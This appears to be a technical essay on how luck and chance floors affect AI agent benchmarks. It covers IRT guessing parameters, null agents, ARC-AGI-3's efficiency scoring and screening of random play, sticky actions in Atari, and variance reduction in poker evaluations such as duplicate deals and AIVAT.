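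Students who make several attempts at their homework offer a rough human parallel. *Extending Item Response Theory to Online Homework* (2014) describes a three-parameter fit to such data. The average guessing parameter was 0.031 for first attempts and 0.019 for all attempts, and including it barely improved the fit. Yet according to the paper, students often guessed randomly on their first attempts whatever the problem's difficulty, a pattern the guessing parameter does not capture. A small guessing parameter is therefore weak evidence that test-takers are not using trial and error.

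### Fixing the floor at a measured value

An evaluator can fix the guessing parameter, c, instead of estimating it from the benchmark results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) fixed it at one over the number of answer options. Choi recommends the same for questions that more than about 90% of test-takers answer correctly, and found that fixing c at its true value instead of estimating it hardly changed the accuracy of people's scores.

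Interactive tasks have no options to count, but an evaluator can measure the floor with a null agent and build the result into the fit. In the model's terms, a null agent has no ability, so its success probability is exactly c. If it passes k₀ of n₀ runs, the evaluator adds this term to the log-likelihood, the quantity that the fitting program maximises:

k₀ log c + (n₀ − k₀) log(1 − c)

A thousand null runs would estimate a floor of 20% to within about 2.5 points, compared with ±23 points from three weak agents. Because c is then fixed, the fit cannot offset a wrong value of c by adjusting a and b. The evaluator can also update the floor whenever the budget or tools change, without waiting for new agents to take the test.

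The method works only if the null agent behaves like the weak agents in the benchmark, which isn't guaranteed. Peh and colleagues face a similar choice in tests where people may use an AI assistant. A candidate without the skill can paste the task into the assistant and submit its reply, so they measure how often such shortcuts succeed before anyone takes the test. They define the floor as the success rate of the best shortcut that requires little effort and none of the target skill.

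That definition suits candidates who are trying to pass by any means. The weak agents on a leaderboard may never find the best shortcut, so their success curve could flatten out at a much lower level. Evaluators need the best shortcut's success rate to judge whether a pass proves skill, but they need weak agents' actual success rate to fit an IRT curve. If the two rates differ widely, it is safer to report both than to use a single value in the model.

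Fixing the guessing parameter c at a measured floor can also make the model impossible to fit. A do-nothing agent passes 23 of the τ²-bench airline tasks, so their measured floor is one. With c = 1, the model gives any failure a probability of zero, so these tasks do not belong in a three-parameter model.

### What published agent studies do

No published study seems to have fitted the three-parameter model to agents on interactive tasks. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) includes one such curve, with c = 0.1, but only to illustrate a theoretical argument about agents in environments. Analyses of real agent results leave out the guessing parameter, some with better justification than others.

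*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) fitted two-parameter models to game-playing agents, using Atari games and a competition with many small video games. They argue that a guessing parameter is inappropriate when a random agent would score poorly, as in a video game. The principle is sound, but each benchmark should be tested to see whether a random agent scores poorly, since random networks solved CartPole more than 3% of the time.

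The CWE-bench analysis uses the one-parameter model. Its floor of zero is easier to defend here because the unrepaired code fails the grader on every task, so an agent that does nothing always fails. Random edits are also unlikely to fix a flaw not named in the instructions without breaking the software. According to the fitted model, the four strongest agents would pass a task of median difficulty 77% of the time and the five weakest 42%. In the same model, 66 of the 250 tasks have an estimated difficulty above the best agent's ability.

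In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) also fitted one-parameter models to four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, which tests software optimisation. They mainly aimed to predict which tasks an agent will solve, including new tasks. Models fitted to all the results ranked passes above failures about 92% to 95% of the time.

That success is only weak evidence about whether the tasks have floors. The measure, AUC, depends only on the order of the predictions, and adding the same floor to every prediction would not change their order. An evaluator looking for a missing floor should instead compare predicted and actual pass rates for the weakest agents on the hardest tasks.

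METR, a research organisation that studies what AI agents can do on their own, uses a related model to calculate an agent's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the agent completes half the time. If t is the task's length and h is the agent's horizon,

P = σ(β (log h − log t))

METR's model uses the logarithm of a task's length as its difficulty and has a slope β for each agent instead of each task. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes METR's results with a two-parameter model and shows that tasks of the same length can differ widely in difficulty. Neither model has a guessing term, so if agents pass a long task by luck, the two-parameter model treats that task as easy.

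METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the time-horizon model to other benchmarks, adding a chance term only for multiple-choice tests. It uses none for the desktop tasks in OSWorld or the web tasks in WebArena. The success rate from guessing on these tasks may well be close to zero, but the absence of answer options does not establish that.

### Slips at the top and luck at the bottom

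METR's model originally had no upper limit, which made its results sensitive to rare failures on easy tasks. In a note from March 2026, METR describes an experiment with the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then the agent with the longest time horizon. Changing every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a pass lowered the agent's estimated 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its record.

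This happens because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. A few failures there flatten the fitted curve, which raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks. One of the alternatives in the note multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so even the easiest task has at least a one-in-200 chance of failure. Research on human error rates inspired the number, but according to the note it was not chosen carefully. On tasks held out from the fit, this version predicted results about as well as the original, and a version that gave all agents the same slope did best.

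Without a floor, lucky passes on very hard tasks can distort the curve in the same way. If the model gives an agent a 0.1% chance on a task and the agent passes, that one result lowers the log-likelihood by as much as ten results that each had a 50% chance. The fitting program can reduce this penalty by flattening the curve or raising the agent's estimated ability. A small floor would allow for the pass without changing the slope or the ability estimate very much. METR's ceiling accounts for failures that have little to do with ability, but not for such passes.

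### How repeated runs should enter the fit

Many benchmarks run each task several times, and how an evaluator combines the runs can hide or inflate a floor. In their main analysis, Ge and colleagues counted a Terminal-Bench task as passed by an agent if at least half of that agent's attempts succeeded.

With five attempts, an agent that passes 20% of its runs by luck passes the task under this rule only 6% of the time, while one that passes 80% of its runs does so 94% of the time. The rule therefore removes most evidence of a floor and makes success appear to rise more steeply with ability. Counting a task as passed if any of the five attempts succeeds instead raises a 20% floor to 67%.

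It is better to keep the counts. If an agent passes k of n runs, its contribution to the log-likelihood is

k log P + (n − k) log(1 − P)

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used this binomial likelihood for CWE-bench, and Ge and colleagues used it in a second analysis of Terminal-Bench. Their conclusions about which methods predict task difficulty stayed the same, so the majority rule did little harm for that purpose, but it would discard much of the evidence relevant to estimating c.

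Another weakness of the binomial likelihood is that it assumes an agent's success rate on a task is exactly what the model predicts from one ability and one difficulty. This leaves out the agent × task interaction, which persists across repeated runs of the same task. In CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had similar overall pass rates, 67% and 64%, but Claude had mixed results on 66 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on only 44. The one-parameter model would predict nearly equal numbers for agents this similar in ability, but the gap is more than two standard errors.

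METR's March note tests a beta-binomial likelihood, which lets each agent's success rate on each task vary around the model's prediction, P. The note sets the variance of this rate to 0.1 × P(1 − P). Eight runs by one agent on one task then count as about 4.7 independent runs (8 / (1 + 7 × 0.1)), and no number of runs counts as more than ten. The ordinary binomial likelihood is still correct for a null agent whose runs are independent, such as one that clicks at random.

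### Passes that do not fit the agent

A guessing parameter models unexpected passes as a property of the task. Person-fit statistics instead flag an agent whose pattern of results is unlikely given its overall ability, such as one that passes hard tasks and fails easy ones.

A common version takes the difference between each result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) and the predicted probability P, squares it, divides by P(1 − P) and averages over all tasks. If the agent's results follow the model, the average should be close to one.

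Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks and each passes five, so the one-parameter model gives them the same ability. Their predicted chance of success ranges from 90% on the easiest task to 10% on the hardest. The first agent passes the five easiest tasks, and its average is 0.36. The second has the same results except that it fails the easiest task and passes the hardest. Each of these two unexpected results adds about 9.5 to the sum, which raises the average to 2.2.

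The choice of model partly determines whether an evaluator flags the agent or blames the task. If the hardest task had a floor of 0.25, the predicted success rate would be 32%, and the pass would contribute only 2.1. *Explanations Based on Item Response Theory (eXirt)* (2022) gives an invented example in which one person misses two questions of medium difficulty but answers the hardest correctly, and treats this as evidence that the hardest question has a high guessing parameter. With so few test-takers, the result could equally mean that this person got lucky or knew that answer.

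Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo's related measure, generality, describes whether an agent is consistently good at easy problems and bad at hard ones. They designed it to detect specialisation, and it summarises the agent as a whole, so it doesn't identify individual suspicious passes.

Specialisation is the main source of false alarms. GPT-6 Astra passed 17 CWE-bench tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 never passed, and Claude passed 33 that GPT-6 Astra never did. These differences may reflect real strengths, or they may reflect safety filters, since the benchmark counts blocked requests as failures. Large benchmarks also produce some unlikely results by chance. With eleven agents and 250 tasks, a rule that flags the least likely 1% of results would flag about 27 agent-task pairs even if the statistical model were perfect.

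Repeated runs help to sort the flags. If the model predicts a 5% success rate, an agent has a 19% chance of passing at least one of four independent runs, so a single pass needs no special explanation. The agent would pass all four only about once in 160,000 cases. That result points to a stable cause, such as a speciality, a memorised solution or a gap in the grader, and the evaluator has to read the runs to find out which.

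## Can an environment be built so that luck does not pay?

Null agents and guessing parameters measure how much luck a finished task allows. A designer can also try to build the task so that luck adds almost nothing to the score. The best-documented attempt is ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation found that random search could beat some of the early games. It changed the games and the scoring, then found that luck still affected the new scores in another way.

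Each game is a series of levels on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The screen changes only when the player acts, and nobody tells the player the goal.

### Random search wins a contest

In the summer of 2025, the foundation released three preview games and held a 30-day contest on three hidden ones. The winner was StochasticGoose, an entry from the research company Tufa Labs. It was a small neural network that learned which actions change the screen and tried those more often. On one public game it made nearly 350 useless clicks before it learned what it could click on. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) gives results for seven entries and classes the first four as "smart random":

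| Entry | Method | Levels completed | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | network that predicts which actions change the screen | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | map of visited screens, pruned by rules | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | map of visited screens | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | random actions filtered by rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
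| Fluxonian | language model with a special-purpose programming language | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | random actions and a language model that watches video | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | language model that often crashed | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people need, so ranking agents by score gives a very different order from ranking them by levels completed. Tomas Engine completed one level in 79 actions and scored slightly higher than the entry that completed twelve levels in 278,158 actions.

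Even a purely random agent did well by number of levels completed. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), which describes the third entry, gave a random agent 4,000 actions per game. The agent completed six levels on the hidden games, while the entry that combined a language model with a programming language completed five. The organisers concluded that random search worked too well on some of the games.

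### Screening games and counting actions

For the full release in March 2026, the organisers had programs play every candidate game at random. According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, random play could not beat any level within 50,000 steps, and could beat only the first level of a game within a million. If random play goes a million steps without a success, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about three per million steps.

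The organisers also mapped each level as a graph, with a node for every state of the game and an arrow for every action that leads from one state to another. They used the graph to calculate, or at least bound, the probability that random play wins, and rejected levels that it would win more than once in 10,000 attempts. They accept that random agents sometimes win first levels, which serve as tutorials. Random play wins the first level of one game, ls20, once in 355 attempts.

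This screening doesn't stop an agent like StochasticGoose, whose choices were better than random. The organisers therefore also made wasted actions expensive. If a typical first-time human player completes a level in h actions and the agent needs a, then

level score = min( 1.15, (h / a)² )

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The organisers squared the ratio because an unsquared one would still give half marks for twice the actions. (The technical report prints the square outside the brackets, which would put the maximum at 1.32, but the official scorer, as *VISTA* (2026) writes it out, limits the squared ratio to 1.15.)

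Levels count in proportion to their number, so level 6 has six times the weight of level 1. If the agent completes the first k of n levels,

game score = min( (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1 × S₁ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + … + n) )

where S is the level score, or zero for an unfinished level. The benchmark score is the average over all games. On the official leaderboard, the organisers also stop an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

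This scoring nearly eliminates the reward for persistence. StochasticGoose used about 14,000 actions for each level it completed, which would score about 0.001% on a level that takes a person 50 actions. According to the MLST podcast's episode notes, the agent's performance collapsed once the organisers added efficiency scoring and unseen games.

### One unlucky choice

After the launch, the organisers noticed what they called a "luck factor". ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level, the player has to make an early choice without enough information to know which option is best. A player who chooses wrongly can no longer finish in the lowest number of actions, however well they play afterwards.

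The original human baseline penalised such a choice heavily. The Decoder reports that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, because the organisers excluded the best player to filter out outliers. But the second-best of ten players has often been lucky as well as skilled.

Suppose a level starts with an unmarked fork, where one path takes 10 actions and the other takes 20. Ten equally skilled players choose at random. There is a 99% chance that at least two of them take the short path, which sets the baseline at 10 actions. An agent with the same skill then scores either 100% or 25%, depending only on which path it happens to take.

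ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April 2026 the baseline moved to the median player on each level and the maximum level score rose from 100% to 115%. With an even number of players, the scorer uses the slower of the two in the middle, so the baseline here is the sixth-best of ten. That player took the short path in only 38% of such groups. In the other 62%, the baseline is 20 actions, and the fork changes the score by only 15 points (115% or 100%). The fork's average effect falls from 74 points to 38, so the new scoring roughly halves the role of luck in this example.

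The higher maximum helps in a different way, by letting good play on some levels make up for one bad level. If an agent clearly beats the baseline on the first five levels of a six-level game and scores 25% on the last, its game score is 89%, compared with 79% under the old rule. *Witness* (2026), a puzzle benchmark that adopted the same scoring, points out that efficient play cannot make up for an unsolved level, because the first term of the game score limits the total to the share of levels completed.

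The organisers estimate that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point. Scores from before and after that date are still not comparable, because the organisers also released revised versions of fifteen games the same day. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) calculates that the human action count for these games rose by 15.8% on average.

### Does efficiency scoring remove luck or move it?

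Efficiency scoring removes most of the benefit of eventually succeeding by luck, but an agent can still benefit from an early lucky success. In the hidden-button example, a random clicker with 350 clicks would average 82% under a pass-or-fail grader. If a typical person needs five clicks and the agent has to stop after 25, random clicking succeeds 12% of the time and has an average level score of only 4.4%. Nearly two thirds of that average comes from hits within the first five clicks, which get full marks or more. The squaring lowers the average much more than the 25-click limit does, since allowing all 350 clicks would raise it only to 4.7%.

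The squared ratio also rewards inconsistency. Suppose a person needs 20 actions. An agent that always takes 40 scores 25%. An agent that takes 20 actions in half its runs and 60 in the other half also averages 40, but its average score is 56% (half of 100% plus half of 11%). An agent that guesses the goal and acts on it immediately can therefore outscore a careful agent with the same average number of actions. Averaging over many levels makes the score more precise but does not remove this advantage.

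### Does it punish exploration?

Some researchers object that an agent given no instructions has to explore a game and shouldn't lose marks for doing so. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) calls the squared ratio a "quadratic exploration penalty" and argues that it favours analysing the screen and planning ahead over trial and error.

The human baseline partly addresses this objection, because the players were also seeing the game for the first time and their action counts include exploration. An agent loses marks only for exploring more than the typical successful player did. But people recognise shapes at a glance, while an agent that receives the grid as numbers may have to press keys to learn what a person can see.

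The scoring also counts only actions in the game, so an agent can reason for as long as it likes. This is more reasonable when actions can cause harm or delay in the work the score is meant to predict. A robot can break something by trying the wrong action, but a coding agent can usually rerun a test many times with little harm or delay, so the squared penalty would be too harsh for coding.

*OPINE-World* (2026) provides some evidence that the score penalises random exploration in particular. It tested an agent on the 25 public games, which have 183 levels, with 400 actions per game. With a component that steers exploration towards what the agent is uncertain about, the agent completed 141 levels and scored 66. Without it, the agent completed 115 levels and scored 53. When the agent without the component also replaced a tenth of its planned action sequences with random exploration, it completed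 106 levels and scored 39. The random exploration reduced the number of levels completed by 8% but the score by 25%.

A pseudonymous forum commenter, momom2, criticises the human baseline instead. ARC Prize's launch announcement, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. But a person scores 100% by matching the baseline on every level, and each level's baseline excludes everyone who failed to complete it. momom2 estimates from the published charts that an average person would score between 40% and 80%.

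Over the 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. On one game, only 2 of 14 people finished. The organisers claim that people can solve every game, but this means only that at least two people solved each one. AI agents did perform poorly at launch, but the squared ratio made the gap between them and people look larger than a count of completed levels would have.

### How agents now reach the top

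The gap has since closed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 99.9% on hidden games and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in December. Both results depend on a scaffold that preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves. With the standard scaffold, which keeps only the notes the model writes, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

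Luck cannot explain scores like these, because a random player almost never matches human efficiency on one level after another. GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and used its own shorthand to track the state and plan. With the standard scaffold, the model scored 62.7% for about $26,000 at the highest reasoning setting and 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium. The medium setting cost more because the model needed more actions, and each action required another call to the model.

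Other successful agents also build a model of the game and test it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it. Their 99% score is somewhat inflated, because they used a different model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the higher score.

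Agents in the foundation's 2026 contest had to run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. The entry tests its ideas with short batches of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. Tufa Labs won the final ranking with 72.56%. The company that had won the preview with a smarter form of random search had by then switched to a language model. Its leading entry in June played by writing and running Python code (ARC Prize, 2026).

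### What each safeguard costs

Putting levels in sequence makes a lucky win much less likely. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of six levels by luck, and the levels are independent, it completes the game only 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). But a capable agent that solves each level 90% of the time also finishes only 53% of games. Sequencing also prevents an agent that gets stuck early from attempting later levels it might have solved. On one ARC-AGI-3 game, 2 of 11 people never got past the second level, while most of the others finished the game.

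Retries weaken this protection. With five tries at each level, the lucky agent completes all six levels 83% of the time, so a sequence also needs a limit on actions. Partial credit also rewards some luck. If every level counted equally, the agent with one try per level would score 16% on average. ARC-AGI-3's weights reduce this to 9%, because the early levels, which the agent is most likely to reach, count least.

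An action limit, however, may stop a slow agent that would have recovered. Because later levels open only when the agent completes the earlier ones, an agent that reaches the limit on level 2 of a six-level game also loses its chance at the remaining four levels, which carry 86% of the weight. The organisers consider the loss from their limit negligible because a level solved with five times the human number of actions is worth only 4%, but that reasoning leaves out the later levels.

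A larger set of possible answers makes blind guessing less effective, but it may also test precision unrelated to the intended skill. Agents can often narrow the choices without understanding the game. The second-placed entry in June had a fallback rule that favoured clicking on small, unusually coloured shapes that looked like buttons, and stopped clicking on types of object that never responded. On a screen with 4,096 cells, such a rule may leave only a few dozen sensible places to click. Designers should therefore test their environments with null agents that follow simple rules like this one, as well as with uniform random clicks.

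Generating a new layout for each run prevents an agent from memorising a solution. It also adds environment luck, so the evaluator has to test many layouts. In the XLand-MiniGrid study, even 64 maps were too few to estimate performance on new maps precisely.

Hidden environments prevent memorisation without making the games random. ARC-AGI-3 keeps 110 of its 135 games hidden. To show why, the organisers released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying recorded human moves. Skilled work on known games also transfers poorly. With a scaffold that Duke University researchers had developed on three public games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one other game and zero on another. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) argues that strategies without intelligent exploration can reach all 25 public games, so the public set cannot separate exploration from simple rules.

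Hidden games are expensive, though. The organisers tested 414 candidate games on more than 450 people, each of whom received at least $115, so participation fees alone came to more than $50,000. Outside researchers can't inspect the hidden games for faults or measure their chance floors, so they have to trust the organisers' checks. Testing can also expose the games, because models that run on a company's servers receive the game screens.

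### Memorised moves in Atari games

An environment with too little randomness can also reward something other than skill. In the 2010s, many researchers tested learning agents on Atari 2600 games, using an emulator called the Arcade Learning Environment. Each game always began in the same state, and the same actions always produced the same result. An agent could therefore do well by finding one good sequence of actions and repeating it.

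In 2015, Marc Bellemare and colleagues described a program called the Brute, which kept a tree of the action sequences it had tried and the points they had earned. It usually followed the best sequence so far and occasionally tried a different action. It did not interpret the screen, yet it outscored the learning agents of the time on a number of games. Its results would have looked reliable on a rerun, since a memorised sequence works every time in an unchanged game.

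Some researchers have tried to prevent memorisation by having the agent wait for a random number of steps, up to 30, at the start of each game. This creates only about 30 different starting points, and the game is still predictable from each of them, so a program could memorise a separate sequence of actions for each starting point.

Marlos Machado and colleagues proposed a better solution in 2018, called sticky actions. At every step, the emulator has a 25% chance of ignoring the agent's new choice and repeating the previous action. A memorised sequence goes off course as soon as a repeat delays one of its changes of action. A sequence with 20 such changes has a 0.75²⁰ chance, or about 0.3%, of running exactly as planned. The Brute's scores fell sharply under sticky actions. An agent that watches the screen can notice the delay and correct for it.

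Sticky actions make scores vary more between runs, because even an excellent player sometimes loses when a move comes too late, so evaluators must average over more games. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this noise by using hidden games. *ARC-AGI-3*, a page from the benchmark's preview period, lists the lack of a true hidden test set among the weaknesses of the earlier Atari work. But a hidden game loses its value once its contents leak, whereas sticky actions let researchers keep using the same public games for years.

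## Can known luck be subtracted from a result?

Poker cannot be played without a shuffle, so the luck cannot be removed from the game. But an evaluator can record each chance event, such as a dealt card, a generated map or a market price, and use the record to make results less noisy. If two agents face the same draws, much of the luck cancels when the evaluator compares them. The evaluator can also estimate how much each draw helped an agent and subtract that amount from its result. The evaluator must know the odds of each draw to do this, which is possible with a deck of cards but not with a market.

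### Giving both agents the same draws

Let X and Y be the scores of two agents in one round of a game, and let x and y be how far each score lies above its own long-run average. The difference between the scores then lies x − y above its average, and

(x − y)² = x² + y² − 2xy

Averaging every term over many rounds gives

Var(X − Y) = Var X + Var Y − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is the average of xy. It equals the product of the scores' correlation and their two standard deviations. It is zero when the draws are independent and positive when the same draws tend to help both agents.

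Suppose two agents' scores each have a standard deviation of 10. With independent draws, the variance of the difference is 100 + 100 = 200. If sharing draws gives the scores a correlation of 0.6, the covariance is 60 and the variance falls to 200 − 120 = 80. The evaluator then needs only 40% as many rounds for the same precision. Sharing draws leaves the average difference unchanged, so it doesn't favour either agent. It increases the variance only when draws that help one agent tend to hurt the other, which makes the covariance negative.

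### When a shared seed stops helping

The easiest way to give two agents the same random draws is to start both games from the same seed, but this may work only until the agents first act differently. Many environments take all their random numbers from a single stream. Suppose one agent opens a chest, and the game uses the fifth random number to fill it. The other agent walks past the chest, so its game uses the fifth number to decide where a monster moves. Every later number may then serve a different purpose in each game, which weakens the correlation between them.

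Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, solved this problem for simulated epidemics. With a single stream of random numbers, adding a vaccine to a simulation could appear to increase disease because everyone's random draws had changed. They used a separate stream for each kind of decision, such as whether a person becomes infected or how long incubation lasts. Each stream moves to a new position at every time step, and each simulated person has a fixed place in the list of draws, so an extra draw for one person doesn't change anyone else's. In some applications, this cut the number of simulations needed by a factor of more than ten.

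A game can match luck between agents by using separate random-number streams for chests and monsters. In poker, shuffling the whole deck in advance is enough, because the next public card is then the same however the players bet. Agents that act differently will still reach different situations, so even well-matched draws lose some of their benefit in a long game.

### 900,000 hands of mirrored poker

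In duplicate poker, two players play each deal twice, swapping seats and cards the second time, which largely cancels out the advantage of the better cards. An agent that wins 40 chips with the better cards and then loses only 25 with the worse ones finishes 15 chips ahead. Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006) point out in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* that people can't reliably forget the first game before playing the second, but a language model can start again with an empty context.

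*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used duplicate deals in a contest between ten language models at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which players can bet all their chips at any time. The contest was held on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Each pair of models played 10,000 deals twice, for a total of 900,000 hands across the 45 pairs. The models played in episodes of 100 hands and could see all the earlier hands of the episode, including the opponent's cards, so they could adapt to each other. Because hands within an episode were therefore not independent, the researchers calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole episodes.

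The table gives each model's winnings in big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand.

| Model | Winnings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47 | 40 to 54 |
| o3 | 30 | 22 to 38 |
| Grok 4 | 27 | 15 to 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 12 to 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 6 to 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 6 | 0 to 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10 | −18 to −2 |
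| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15 | −19 to −11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19 | −27 to −10 |
| GPT-5 mini | −95 | −103 to −87 |

The contest clearly identified the best and worst models but did not settle the full ranking. Only three of the nine pairs of neighbours in the table have intervals that don't overlap. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference, but in the other six pairs the gap is less than two standard errors (treating the errors as independent). If o3's true lead over Grok 4 is the observed 2.6 big blinds, confirming it would take about 60 times as many hands.

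The ranking also depends on who took part. Grok 4 came third but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It ranked that high because it won a few matchups by large margins. For example, it won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini.

### Subtracting the luck of the cards

Duplicate deals require playing each hand twice and still leave a lot of noise. Control variates are an alternative that works on a single play of each hand. A control variate is a quantity that varies with the result and has a known average. The evaluator measures how far the quantity is from its average and subtracts that difference from the result.

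In poker, the control variate comes from a value function V, which estimates from the state of the hand how much the player will win. After each chance event, the evaluator takes the change in V, minus the change expected before the card appeared, and subtracts it from the result. The value before the event cancels, leaving

adjusted result = result − sum over chance events of (V after the event − average V over all possible outcomes)

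Suppose a player receives a high or a low card with equal probability, and wins 12 chips on average with a high card and loses 8 with a low one. The true average is +2. The table shows what happens with different value functions, ignoring any other variation:

| Value function (high, low) | Subtracted (high, low) | Adjusted result (high, low) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
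| None | 0, 0 | 12, −8 | 2 | 10 |
| Accurate: 12, −8 | 10, −10 | 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Crude: 5, −5 | 5, −5 | 7, −3 | 2 | 5 |
| Backwards: −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 17, −13 | 2 | 15 |

The average stays at 2 even when the value function is backwards, because the amounts subtracted always average zero as long as the odds of each card are known. A poor value function makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased for any value function, and that every unbiased estimate based on the same known odds can be written in this form.

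They tested the method with DIVAT, which Billings and Kan had developed in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*. Its value function assumes that both players follow a simple betting policy written by experts. In 70,000 hands of a program playing itself, DIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 4.9 to 2.1 small bets per hand (the small bet is the fixed raise in the early rounds). Without the correction, the same precision would have required 5.7 times as many hands.

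DIVAT corrects for the cards but not for the players' own random choices, such as bluffing one time in five. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) also corrects for these choices when the evaluator knows a player's strategy, by treating them as chance events with known odds. It also averages over the other private cards that player could have held, since the opponent couldn't see the player's cards and would have acted the same way.

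In matches between poker programs, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 68%, leaving about a tenth of the variance. Burch and colleagues report an 85% reduction for the 44,852 hands that the program DeepStack played against 33 professionals, equivalent to playing 44 times as many hands. DeepStack's estimated winnings barely changed, from 49.2 ± 22.0 to 48.6 ± 4.0 big blinds per 100 hands. Those intervals imply a factor nearer 30 than 44. Results against individual players changed more. DeepStack lost 8.7 ± 75.3 to Dmitry Lesnoy in actual chips, but its AIVAT estimate was a win of 41.1 ± 13.8.

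### AIVAT with language models

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) used AIVAT to test 14 language models against a strong poker program, with 5,000 hands per model. All of them lost, and GPT-5.3 did best, losing 16 big blinds per 100 hands with a standard deviation of 3. In Game Arena, GPT-5.2's interval corresponds to a standard error of about 3.6 after 180,000 hands. AIVAT therefore achieved similar precision with a thirty-sixth of the hands, though the comparison is rough because the opponents and the number of chips per hand differed.

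Provost and colleagues report that correcting for luck cuts the number of hands needed by a factor of ten, while *PokerSkill* (2026) reports a factor of about thirty on the same platform. At *PokerSkill*'s prices of $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands, 5,000 corrected hands cost $350 to $1,500, and the 150,000 uncorrected hands needed for the same precision would cost $10,500 to $45,000.

*AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) found a median 54-fold reduction in variance across 15 language-model configurations, and also studied when an evaluator can stop. An evaluator who checks an ordinary confidence interval after every hand and stops at the first favourable result gives chance many opportunities to produce one. In the paper's simulated leaderboard, this produced false positives for 61% of agents with no real advantage. The paper recommends intervals designed to remain valid however often the evaluator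 checks. With the approximate version, AIVAT reached a precision of ±0.5 big blinds per hand after a median of 57 hands, but that is ±50 per 100 hands, too coarse to separate most of the Game Arena models. The approximate intervals also missed the true value in 12% of tests on corrected hands, compared with the intended 5%. An exact version avoids this problem but gained little from AIVAT, because its width depends heavily on the largest possible result.

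### Why the value function must come first

Any value function is guaranteed to be unbiased, but only if the evaluator chooses it before seeing the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) took 10,000 hands that the poker program Pluribus had played against professionals and fitted the value function to those same hands. When they fitted it to minimise the variance, every player appeared to win about 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. By fitting it to other targets, they could make Pluribus appear to have won or lost, in either case with overwhelming statistical significance.

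Correcting for luck can reverse the outcome of a match. Pluribus finished the original experiment with fewer chips than it started with, and the claim that it was superhuman depended on the AIVAT correction. Kim and Sandholm consider that claim correct. But readers can trust a reversal only if the evaluator fixed the value function in advance or, as Li, Chen and Huang allow, updated it using only earlier hands.

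### What the correction leaves behind

Subtracting the luck of the draw leaves the agent's own randomness in the result. In the earlier game, whose generator makes 30% of maps easy, an agent might pass 65% of easy maps and 15% of hard ones. If 38 of 100 maps happen to be easy, its expected score is 34% instead of 30%. An easy map raises its chance of passing by 50 points, so the evaluator subtracts 0.5 × (38% − 30%), or 4 points. This correction removes only a quarter of the variance in a single run (0.5² × 0.21 out of 0.21), and the rest is run noise.

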